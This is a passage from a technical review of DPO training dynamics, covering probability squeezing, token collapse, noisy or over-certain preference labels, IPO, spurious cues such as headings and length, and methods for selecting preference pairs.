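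Other evidence for the SFT term is weak. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a preference loss with an SFT term and found little decline in the preferred responses' probability, but it didn't run the same training without the term. Razin's evidence for all three remedies comes from two models, the larger with 8 billion parameters, and a few hundred prompts from one safety benchmark. Razin's team doesn't claim that displacement is usually catastrophic, and points out that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

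## When the rejected response is already improbable

Preference data written by people or other models often contains rejected responses that the model being trained would almost never produce. DPO still lowers the probability of these responses, even though it is already low. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, showed that this mostly redistributes probability among the other outputs, which they call the *squeezing effect*. The most likely output gains probability and most others lose some, including good answers that appear in no pair.

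DPO's weight doesn't prevent squeezing, because it depends on how far a pair has moved from the reference model and not on how probable its responses are. A rejected response with a log-probability of −95 starts with the same weight of 0.5 as one at −20. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process images as well as text, calls very improbable rejected responses *easy negatives* and argues that the weight often shrinks too little to suppress their gradient. It also describes the loss on these pairs as small, but that is true only after training has widened the margin.

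### One push on an unlikely token

Suppose a model begins its answer about Australia's capital with "The" 60% of the time, "Canberra" 30%, "It" 9% and "O" 1%. The rejected response is a couplet that begins "O Sydney", so training pushes "O" down. If nothing else shares the scores behind these probabilities, a step of size $\eta$ changes the score of token $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]\big)$$

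where $y$ is the token being pushed down and the last term is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. With $\eta = 1$, the score of "O" falls by 0.99, and the other scores rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. Raising a competitor's score makes "O" less likely too, and raising the likeliest competitor's score does so most efficiently.

| | The | Canberra | It | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
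| Push "O" down | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Push "O" down again | 0.775 | 0.187 | 0.038 | 0.0005 |
| Push "The" down instead | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| Push "O" down and "It" up | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.213 | 0.003 |

The first push lowers the probability of "O" by 0.008 but raises that of "The" by 0.083. Most of that gain comes from "Canberra" and "It", which were not rejected. By the second push, "O" has almost no probability left, yet "The" gains another 0.092. Pushing "The" down instead raises the probability of all three other tokens.

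A step of 1 is large, but tiny steps have the same effect on a smaller scale. To first order, a token other than $y$ gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. Here it is 0.458, so the threshold is 0.448 when training pushes "O" down. Only "The" has a probability above that. When training pushes "The" down, the threshold is negative and every other token gains. The threshold is zero when the distribution is completely flat. The effect is therefore strongest when the model is confident and the rejected token is improbable.

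Ren and Sutherland prove that one such step always lowers the probability of the pushed token and always raises that of the most likely other token. They also simulated a model with 50 possible outputs, a few of them fairly likely. Pushing down an output with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the probability of the most likely output and lowered the probabilities of all the rest, including the other fairly likely ones.

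This happens one token at a time. A couplet can be very improbable as a whole even when most of its words are easy to predict from the words before them. Lowering a predictable word's probability spreads that probability to the alternatives, so the squeezing comes from the surprising words, such as the opening "O".

### Squeezing is not the same as displacement

Likelihood displacement means that the preferred response loses probability, whereas squeezing means that probability moves to the likeliest output. If the preferred response is already the likeliest output, squeezing makes it *more* likely. Displacement can also occur without squeezing, as in the earlier example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", where probability moved from the likeliest token to "Yes", which had started at 0.05. Some papers nevertheless treat the two terms as synonyms, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit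 Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

Squeezing also cancels when both responses act on the same prediction. Suppose the preferred response begins with "It". DPO pushes "It" up and "O" down with equal strength, so the probability terms in the two updates cancel. The score of "It" rises by 1, the score of "O" falls by 1, and the other scores don't change. As the table's last row shows, "It" then gains probability and "The" loses some. The preferred token gains probability regardless of the starting probabilities, because its score rises and no other token's does.

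In a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) accepts this point, which Razin and colleagues had raised against squeezing as an explanation of displacement. Ren replies that the cancellation is complete only at the first token where the responses differ. After that, the preceding text differs, so the downward push on a rejected token has no matching upward push. Squeezing can then occur at every surprising word in the rest of the couplet. However, this can lower the *preferred* response's probability only if the two responses' predictions also share parameters.

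To check that the pushes don't cancel overall, Ren trained a small model on random sequences to predict each of 16 tokens from the one before. Raising the probability of some sequences made the predictions flatter, but raising some and lowering others made them more peaked. This is weak evidence for squeezing, because training on uniformly random tokens pulls predictions towards a flat distribution, and adding equal downward pushes removes that pull. The scores could then drift apart by chance, which would also produce peaks.

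Luo and colleagues describe squeezing in terms of *sharpness*, which is how strongly the loss curves as the scores change. They track the *residual*, the predicted probabilities minus the target, which gives the labelled token a probability of 1. An ordinary training step shrinks the residual, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. A downward push reverses the sign of the step, so the residual grows fastest in those same directions. With an effective step of 0.5, for example, the residual grows by 20% in a direction with a curvature of 0.4 and by 1% in a direction with a curvature of 0.02.

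The analysis uses the same simplified model as Ren and Sutherland's, with fixed hidden states and a separate downward push. It therefore describes the same mechanism in more detail, and the cancellation objection applies to it too. Luo and colleagues do show that the description suggests a useful intervention. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters to discourage steep curvature. To reduce computation, their version shifts only the output layer. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall of rejected ones and stopped the most confident outputs from gaining probability. The method could also help by regularising training in general, so its success doesn't establish that curvature was the cause.

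### Measurements on language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses not used in training, such as rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, unrelated sentences and random strings of words.

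Over a long DPO run, all of these lost probability, and so did the preferred responses. Rephrasings of the rejected responses lost it faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, so the models were still learning the preference. The lost probability went to the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred responses. The summed log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90.

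The models' predictions clearly became much more concentrated. Which tokens gained probability is less certain, because the measure appears to use the most likely token at each checkpoint, which may not be the token that was most likely at the start.

Two other results fit the squeezing account. Random strings of words resemble neither response, yet they lost probability much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate. The fall was also steeper after ten passes of SFT on the preferred responses than after one. Extra SFT makes predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less probable, and both changes reduce the number of tokens that can gain probability when DPO pushes a rejected response down.

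Ren attributes the fall in a preferred response's probability mainly to the other pairs in the dataset. In one pass over 5,000 pairs, training directly raises that probability once, while each of the 4,999 other rejected responses may lower it slightly through shared parameters. The other preferred responses also affect it, but Ren argues that training on a preferred response raises the probability of only similar text, whereas squeezing lowers the probability of nearly everything except the most probable output. The probability of random strings also falls, which supports this argument, although the experiments don't measure each effect separately.

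Some of the trained models also wrote degenerate text, such as an answer that thanked the user over and over. Concentrated predictions make such loops more likely, because a model that strongly favours one continuation is less likely to stop repeating a phrase.

### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If squeezing is worst for improbable rejected responses, a developer could make those responses more probable before DPO. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both responses in each pair. SFT on the preferred responses alone may raise the probability of the rejected ones at first, but in their experiments that probability fell again as training continued. Adding the rejected responses to the SFT data made them much more probable when DPO began, and hardly changed how fast the preferred ones gained probability.

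The team compared the two recipes on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model went through two passes of SFT and then identical DPO training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then judged answers to 1,000 test prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model that had trained on both responses.

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
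| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, training on the rejected responses had made the answers slightly worse. After DPO, the model trained this way was ahead, though Claude's 51.5% is too close to even to be strong evidence. The likeliest-token total dropped sharply at the start of DPO and stayed lower than in the standard recipe, as expected if training is now pushing down likely text.

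The comparison has two weaknesses. The new recipe doubled the number of SFT examples, so the model also had more training. The judges didn't compare degenerate answers, which were less common under the new recipe, so the win rates may understate its advantage.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested the same remedy on Pythia-410M with 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs. These are the average changes in log-probability during DPO:

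| SFT before DPO | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses only | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| Both responses | −12.2 | −21.1 | −20.3 |

SFT on both responses reduced the drop for unrelated responses by about a quarter but didn't reduce it for preferred ones. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that a better starting point isn't enough and propose changing the loss function instead (discussed in the section on loss changes). Their result also supports treating squeezing and displacement as separate problems, since SFT reduced one without the other. It doesn't contradict Ren and Sutherland's win rates, because the model was smaller and these figures don't measure answer quality.

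The remedy is risky when rejected responses are harmful, because SFT teaches the model to write them and DPO may not fully reverse this. Ren considers the method generally safe only when the rejected response is slightly worse than the preferred one. For other data, Ren suggests either SFT on a wide variety of acceptable answers or removing sensitive passages from the rejected responses first.

Sampling pairs from the model also avoids improbable rejected responses, and Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason such pairs often work better. But sampling from the model doesn't prevent displacement, as Razin's experiment with refusals the model wrote itself showed.

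### Collapse onto a token the model hardly ever used

A model can also start repeating a token that had a very low probability before training. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026) trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses about driving, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token and uses no reference model. The trained model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when writing an answer, it almost always repeated the meaningless token "textt".

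Of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed when trained for up to six times the original length. Twelve collapsed to a single token, and two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". In the original models, the tokens that later took over typically had log-probabilities 17 to 39 units below that of the most likely token. Squeezing would have made such tokens even less likely.

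Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden state. They subtracted the base model's hidden state from the trained model's at each position and averaged the differences. This average, which they call the *common-mode offset*, was nearly the same for every prompt and similar in preferred and rejected responses. The ranking loss hardly changes when the scores of the preferred and rejected responses fall together. In four collapsed models, the offset lowered scores by 15 to 65 per token but changed the average margin by at most 2.7.

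The offset visibly damages the output once it raises an unlikely token above the base model's top choice. If the base model scores "The" 20 points above "textt", an offset that favours "textt" by 15 points leaves "The" ahead, and one that favours it by 25 puts "textt" on top. The researchers call the ratio of the offset to the base model's lead the *dose*, here 0.75 and 1.25. Across 510 checkpoints, no single token took over most positions while the median dose was below 1, and a dose above 1 did not always lead to a takeover.

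They also added the offset to the hidden states of an untrained base model, which made the model repeat the same token on every test prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed Llama model's scores cut its share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. These tests are much stronger evidence of causation than tracking probabilities is.

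Training the model to make rejected responses less likely seems to point the offset towards a particular token. SFT alone also produced a sizeable shared offset, but it raised no token's score by more than 3.4. When the team excluded the offset from the rejected side of the ranking loss, most of it remained in the Llama model but no longer pointed towards one token, and the collapse didn't occur.

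The table compares losses used to train Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. Ordinary DPO did not collapse. SimPO is a DPO variant that averages log-probabilities per token and has no reference model. "Demand" is roughly the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, in log-probability per token, beyond which a loss no longer widens the gap. The win rate is how often the trained model's answers were judged better than the starting model's.

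| Loss | Training length | Demand | Dose | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Same, with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

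A reference model made no difference to the collapse. DPO is protected because it sums log-probabilities over the response, which spreads the required margin over many tokens. Li and colleagues count a loss as satisfied at a margin of 5, where the weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting value. With a beta of 0.1 and the data's average response length of 182 tokens, DPO needs 5 / (0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 per token. By the same formula, either lowering beta to 0.01 or shortening responses to about 18 tokens would raise this to about 2.7, slightly more than SimPO requires. Li and colleagues didn't test DPO under either condition.

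SimPO's first row shows a different failure. Its answers were rarely repetitive, but they turned into strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored the starting model's answers higher more than 90% of the time. Adding SimPO's offset to the base model didn't reproduce this failure, so the offset doesn't explain every kind of damage. Starting from an SFT model gave much better results, with a win rate of 63% after the usual amount of training and 34% after three times that amount.

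None of these failures would have been obvious from ranking accuracy. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and win rate.

### One mechanism or several

These findings involve more than one mechanism. The sharpness analysis and Ren and Sutherland's account both describe what a softmax does when training pushes down an improbable token. ECHO's offset acts through the hidden state and can promote a token that squeezing would suppress. The offset also differs from the effect behind Razin's "No" and "Yes" example, where the hidden state moved along the difference between two particular tokens.

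The tokens that gain probability can help tell the mechanisms apart. Squeezing raises the probability of whichever token was already most likely at each position, so the token that gains varies with the text. A common offset raises the same token or family of tokens nearly everywhere. In Razin's account, the tokens that gain depend on the pair. Several of these effects could operate in one training run, and none of the studies measures their relative contributions to ordinary DPO.

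### What the downward push contributes

Removing the downward push altogether would avoid these problems, but it could also remove something useful. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) separated the effect of the downward push on rejected responses from that of the upward push on preferred ones. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, after SFT, and collected the final models' answers to held-out prompts. They then calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the DPO gradient would make those final answers more or less likely.

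For Pythia on UltraFeedback prompts, the upward push caused most of the movement towards the model's final answers, and the downward push had no clear tendency to move the model towards them. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which weren't in the training data, the upward push moved both models towards their final answers early in training, while the downward push moved them away. Late in training, the downward push moved them towards those answers.

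Llama 3.2 models trained only with downward pushes, in a test of making them forget specific information, behaved differently and moved steadily towards their final answers. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against predicting a whole DPO run from the effect of one isolated push, as the squeezing analysis does. The one-step arithmetic still holds, but their results limit what it can explain.

They suggest that the late downward push may help DPO generalise to new prompts. Their calculation can't establish this, because it measures movement towards the final answers, not the quality of those answers. A separate test suggests that both pushes are useful. Win rates fell when the researchers removed the downward push early in training or the upward push late in training, even though each was moving the model away from its final answers on the new prompts at that stage.

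## Wrong labels and unintended differences between the two responses

A preference label can mislead a model in three ways. The label can be *reversed*, as when someone marks "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as the preferred answer. A single label also records only which answer won, so the DPO loss treats the preference as *certain* even if both answers are acceptable and raters would pick the winner only four times out of five. Finally, a correct label can come with an *irrelevant difference* between the answers. If the Canberra answer is in bold type and the Sydney answer isn't, the model may learn to use bold type as well as, or instead of, giving the right city.

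### Reversed labels

A reversed pair pushes the model the wrong way, and DPO's weight strengthens that push as training goes on. If correct pairs have taught a model to separate right from wrong answers about capitals by a margin of 2.0, a similar pair with its label reversed has a margin of −2.0 and pushes about seven times as hard as another correct pair. If 10% of such pairs are reversed at random, the opposing pushes balance at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If 25% are, they balance at 1.1, which at a beta of 0.1 still allows a change of 11 in log-probability. Random errors like these therefore weaken what the model learns without reversing it, but consistent errors can reverse it, for example when a judge always prefers the more confident answer.

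Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five open datasets. They scored both responses in each pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and counted how often the preferred response scored higher. It did so in only 70–80% of the pairs in the Tülu 3 data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a general mixture called ORPO. The share was higher in the fifth dataset, which consists of computer programs and whose creators made the rejected versions by inserting bugs.

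The reward model disagrees with the labels on the remaining 20–30% of pairs, but that doesn't mean those labels are wrong. If the labels are right 90% of the time, the reward model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. Agreement would also be 74% if every label were correct and the reward model were right 74% of the time.

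Some of the disputes also have more specific causes. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses the same score, so the labels for those pairs are arbitrary. For HelpSteer, Djuhera's team built the pairs from the mean of the human ratings, which cover complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A long-winded answer could therefore get a higher mean without being more helpful.

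FsfairX isn't an independent check on UltraFeedback either, because its training data included that dataset. A second reward model, Skywork, produced a similar distribution of score differences on the Tülu 3 and ORPO data, with more extreme values in both directions, but this doesn't show that the two models ranked the same pairs contrary to their labels. A dataset can work well even when many of its labels are disputed. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted about a fifth of the labels that Geng and colleagues assigned by model size, yet training on those pairs matched the results of training on Tülu 3's own data.

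Training experiments give better evidence that some disputed pairs do harm. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, Djuhera's team kept only the pairs in which the preferred response had the higher reward. This raised the average benchmark score by 0.72 points for a Llama 3.1 8B model and by 0.37 for a Qwen 2.5 7B model. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered the scores by 1.08 and 0.67. The team concludes that the order of the two rewards is a better filter than the size of the gap. The second filter also discards at least 60% of the data, so having fewer pairs may explain part of the drop.

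The same check was one of the filters behind the team's own mixture, UltraMix. The first version kept pairs that passed the check, had a clear prompt and had a preferred response with a reasonably high reward. The team then restored some mathematics and code pairs that the other filters had removed, and finally some requests for information and reasoning problems. Scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

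| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 | 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version of UltraMix gained about 2 points over the Tülu 3 data for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen, and it beat every source dataset on six other models. But the first version, which already excluded the disputed pairs, gained only 0.20 and 0.92 points. Most of the improvement came after the team rebalanced the tasks, so UltraMix is better evidence for a good mix of prompts than for correcting labels. The two versions also differ in more than the added pairs, since UltraFeedback's share fell from 15% to 4%.

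### Labels treated as certain

Disagreement among raters limits the ideal margin, as the earlier example with a hundred raters showed, but a single label sets no limit. If raters would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, the ideal margin is 1.39, but a single label makes it infinite, and one time in five that label is also reversed. Even with three raters, all three would choose A about half the time, and the measured preference would again be 100%.

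Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite ideal margin weakens the constraint from the reference model. A larger beta keeps the ideal model closer to the reference when the ideal margin is finite, but when it is infinite, the ideal model gives the rejected response a probability of zero at any beta. The problem matters most for small datasets with many possible responses, where a typical rejected response appears in only one comparison and loses it.

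They suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less from this. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it gives even a response that is always preferred a finite score, which the KL penalty can balance. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

Their remedy changes what the training rewards. Let $q$ be the probability that a rater prefers a response to an alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average of $\log(q/(1-q))$, minus the KL penalty. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.8 is then worth 1.39, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth 2.31, even though raters would hardly notice the second improvement. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) maximises $q$ itself, so the same two improvements are worth 0.3 and 0.009. Since $q$ can't exceed one, the penalty always has a limited gain to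 set against it. For a recorded pair, this leads to the loss

$$\Big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO therefore has a target for the difference between the two changes in log-probability. The target is 5 at a beta of 0.1 and 1 at a beta of 0.5. If training has raised the difference to 20, as in the first worked example of DPO, IPO lowers it again. The target margin is always 0.5, where a DPO pair still has a weight of 0.38.

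Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and IPO with two responses that the reference model considers equally likely, one of which always wins. The ideal DPO model always gives the winner, whatever the beta. The ideal IPO model gives it 62% of the time at a beta of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.1. The two methods therefore produce almost the same model in this example at DPO's usual beta of 0.1, and IPO's advantage is that raising beta keeps the model closer to the reference. In a simulation with three responses, DPO at every beta tested put nearly all the probability on the response that won both its comparisons, while IPO stayed near the reference model when beta was large.

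The paper contains no experiments with language models. Ordinary DPO runs make only one or a few passes through the data, so they stop long before margins become infinite, and the researchers mention early stopping as a partial remedy. IPO also has a drawback, because it sets the same target whether the preferred response is slightly or vastly better. It limits how far a reversed label can push the model but does not correct the label.

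### Three headings over two

A tiny irrelevant difference can greatly change a model's behaviour. In a controlled test, Geng and colleagues prepared responses with fixed numbers of bold section headings, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on them, and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings in preferred response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
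|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings moved the model's average towards three. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the average far beyond anything in the data, until the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated headings. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed, so DPO alone didn't cause the increase.

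Geng's team defined more headings as better for this test and counted the result as a success for delta learning. The same data would be a serious problem for a developer who never wanted headings. No response in the three-over-two dataset has more than three headings, so the preferred responses would look normal on their own. The developer would have to compare them with the rejected responses to notice the problem.

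### A small imbalance

In that test, the preferred response always had more headings. Real traits separate the two sides less cleanly, but at a low beta even a slight imbalance can matter. Suppose bulleted lists appear in 55% of preferred responses and 45% of rejected ones, independently of everything else. The effect on the ideal DPO model follows from counting pairs:

1. Only the preferred response has a list in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of pairs.
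2. Only the rejected response has one in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. In the other pairs, both have lists or neither does.
3. Where the responses differ in this respect, the one with the list wins about 60% of the time. The loss is lowest at a margin of log(30.25/20.25), or 0.40, in favour of lists.
4. At a beta of 0.1, this margin requires a change of 4.0 in log-probability, which multiplies the odds of a list by about 55.

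A model that used lists in half its answers would then use them in 98%. (The formula for the ideal model in the section on response quality gives the same result.) The table shows the outcome for other imbalances and other values of beta, always starting from 50%:

| Share of preferred / rejected responses with the trait | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% / 49% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
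| 55% / 45% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% / 40% | 69% | 84% | 99.97% |

These figures assume unlimited data and training that reaches the minimum of the loss, so a real run will usually change the model less. The calculation applies to wanted traits too. If raters only slightly prefer lists, a model that uses them in 98% of its answers has exaggerated that preference. Raising beta reduces the exaggeration, but it also reduces how much the model learns from every other difference in the data.

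### Length

Length is the most familiar unintended difference. Earlier studies cited in *More is Less*, by Wang and colleagues, found that models trained with DPO can learn that longer answers are better and then produce excessively long ones. The Olmo team limited the length difference in its chat pairs for a similar reason.

The direction of the length bias depends on the data. Wang's team paired a dataset's human-chosen responses, as the preferred ones, with the trained model's own, as the rejected ones. The rejected responses were much longer than the preferred ones with prompts from SafeRLHF, but shorter with prompts from UltraFeedback. The same method could therefore teach a model to write shorter responses with SafeRLHF and longer ones with UltraFeedback.

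A developer can match the lengths of the two responses, but that removes only one cue. When Wang and colleagues made the average lengths similar in the safety data, the share of successful jailbreak attacks on the trained model fell from 51% to 49%. Matching averages is also a weak control, because the responses in a pair can still differ greatly in length.

### When the source reveals the label

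When a fixed rule always prefers one source, the preferred responses also carry that source's habits. This creates the same problem as an over-certain label, because training rewards an ever larger margin when a cue predicts the label perfectly.

In the safety comparison described earlier, Wang and colleagues tested each trained model with 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harmfulness score, 5 out of 5. These are the averages over their six models:

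| Preferred response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | – | 26% |
| Best from a pool of 6 models | Worst from the same pool | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55% |
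| Human-chosen, from the dataset | The model's own | 57% |

In the last three rows, the source alone determines the label. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, the training loss dropped to near zero within the first few steps, while with the model's own pairs it fell slowly. A linear classifier could also tell GPT-4o's responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang's team infers that the models reduced the loss by learning superficial features and learned little about safety.

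The team couldn't identify those features. Besides matching lengths, they removed stray formatting marks from the pairs with human-chosen responses, and the attack rate went from 51% to 60%. They also matched how relevant the two responses were to the prompt, which gave a rate of 53%. With 100 test requests, chance can move the rate by several points, so none of these controls clearly helped.

Style cues may be only part of the explanation. The fixed rule assigns labels without comparing the responses, and the models had already been through SFT on safety data, so some of the rejected responses were probably sound refusals, and their labels would be reversed. The trained model also gave the preferred responses lower probability than its own, which can cause the problems described in earlier sections. The ranking also depends partly on the measure. On an older test that checks for stock refusal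 phrases, the pool of 11 models did better than the model's own pairs: an average of 36% of attacks succeeded, compared with 54%.

The Gemma and Mistral pairs, which Huang and Goyal labelled in two ways, show the separate effect of the labelling rule more clearly. They asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in 200 pairs and counted those that were relevant improvements, such as greater helpfulness. They compared Llama 2's answers before and after training in the same way.

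| Labels | Relevant improvements in the pairs | Relevant improvements in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 40% | 29% |
| Gemma always preferred | 36% | 19% |

The texts are identical, so the labels caused the difference. A gap of about 4 points in the data became a gap of about 10 points in the model's behaviour. This fits the calculation with lists, although a sample of 200 pairs is too small to measure the amplification precisely. Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar gap after training, with 34% and 23%.

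A developer can run the classifier test before training. If a simple model predicts the preferred response on unseen pairs almost perfectly, it is worth checking what the model relies on. Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack rates at moderate separability, and suggest that pairs very hard to tell apart carry too weak a signal. But high separability does not prove that a dataset is faulty, because a classifier could also easily separate refusals from harmful answers, and a safety dataset should contain that difference.

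### Selecting pairs by their differences

Some filters target a known fault, as when Xu's team removed pairs of two unsafe responses, or Razin's team removed pairs with high CHES scores. Huang and Goyal propose a more general measure, the *distance-calibrated reward margin* (DCRM), which compares the quality gap with the total amount of difference:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

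Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward model's scores, $e$ is the number of token edits between the responses, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose one pair has a quality gap of 0.030, 500 edits and a log-probability difference of 49. Its score is 0.0075/550, or about 0.000014. Another pair has a smaller gap of 0.024, but only 320 edits and a log-probability difference of 29. It scores 0.0060/350, or about 0.000017, so a developer using this measure would choose it over the first.

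Across the datasets that Huang and Goyal tested, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the quality gap alone. The quality gap is still essential, evidently because minimising every difference between the responses also removes the useful ones. When they selected pairs from Llama 2's own samples using only the two distances, the model scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 22.4 using the full DCRM and 12.6 before training.

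For those samples, though, the full measure did no better than taking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which also gave 22.4. It helped more when the responses came from other models, where irrelevant differences are larger. The measure also favours short responses, because the edit count isn't divided by length.

### A pair's value depends on the model

DCRM uses the reference model only to measure log-probabilities, but *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same pair can help one model and harm another. The capitals example makes this plausible. A pair that prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" may correct a model that usually gets the answer wrong, while a model that always gets it right has little to learn from it except the incidental differences between the responses.

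They measured a pair's *influence* by taking the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient on a separate validation set. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the pair should also reduce the validation loss. They calculated influence for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and two small models, divided the pairs into thirds, and continued training on each third.

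Training on the low-influence third made the models worse at ranking unseen pairs, while training on the middle third improved them steadily. The high-influence third helped at first, but then the loss on unseen pairs rose even as their average margin kept growing, because the models widened the margin on a few pairs and narrowed it on many others. Zhang and colleagues explain that the validation labels are imperfect too, so pairs that match them very closely may not reflect what people prefer.

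Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so the team devised a substitute that takes five minutes. They first train the model briefly on the preference data, then train a copy further on the validation set. For each pair, they calculate the model's margin and how much lower the loss is under the copy. They keep pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures, then train again on that selection. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates against the SFT model:

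| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% in the middle range | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The pairs that the last method dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The middle-range selection also did best with three smaller Pythia models. Its lower cut-off probably removes many reversed labels, since a model trained on the other pairs will tend to rank the two responses the other way. The upper cut-off may remove pairs that an obvious cue makes too easy. The experiments don't test either explanation. A model trained on the dropped pairs still beat the SFT model more often than not.

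The evidence that a pair's value depends on the model is more indirect. The pairs selected for different models overlapped only partly, and more within the Pythia family than between families. Random variation in the measures could produce some of that mismatch. Training each model on the pairs chosen for another would test the claim more directly. If the claim holds, a developer can correct reversed labels once for everyone, but has to repeat this kind of selection, including the preliminary training, for each new model.

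## Changes to the loss that limit the push on rejected responses

A developer who can't replace a poor set of pairs can still change how the loss uses them. Most proposals weaken the downward push on rejected responses, strengthen the upward push on preferred ones, or both.

There is less freedom here than the number of published losses suggests. For a single pair, any loss computed from the two responses' log-probabilities moves the parameters in the direction

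$$a_w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; a_l\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

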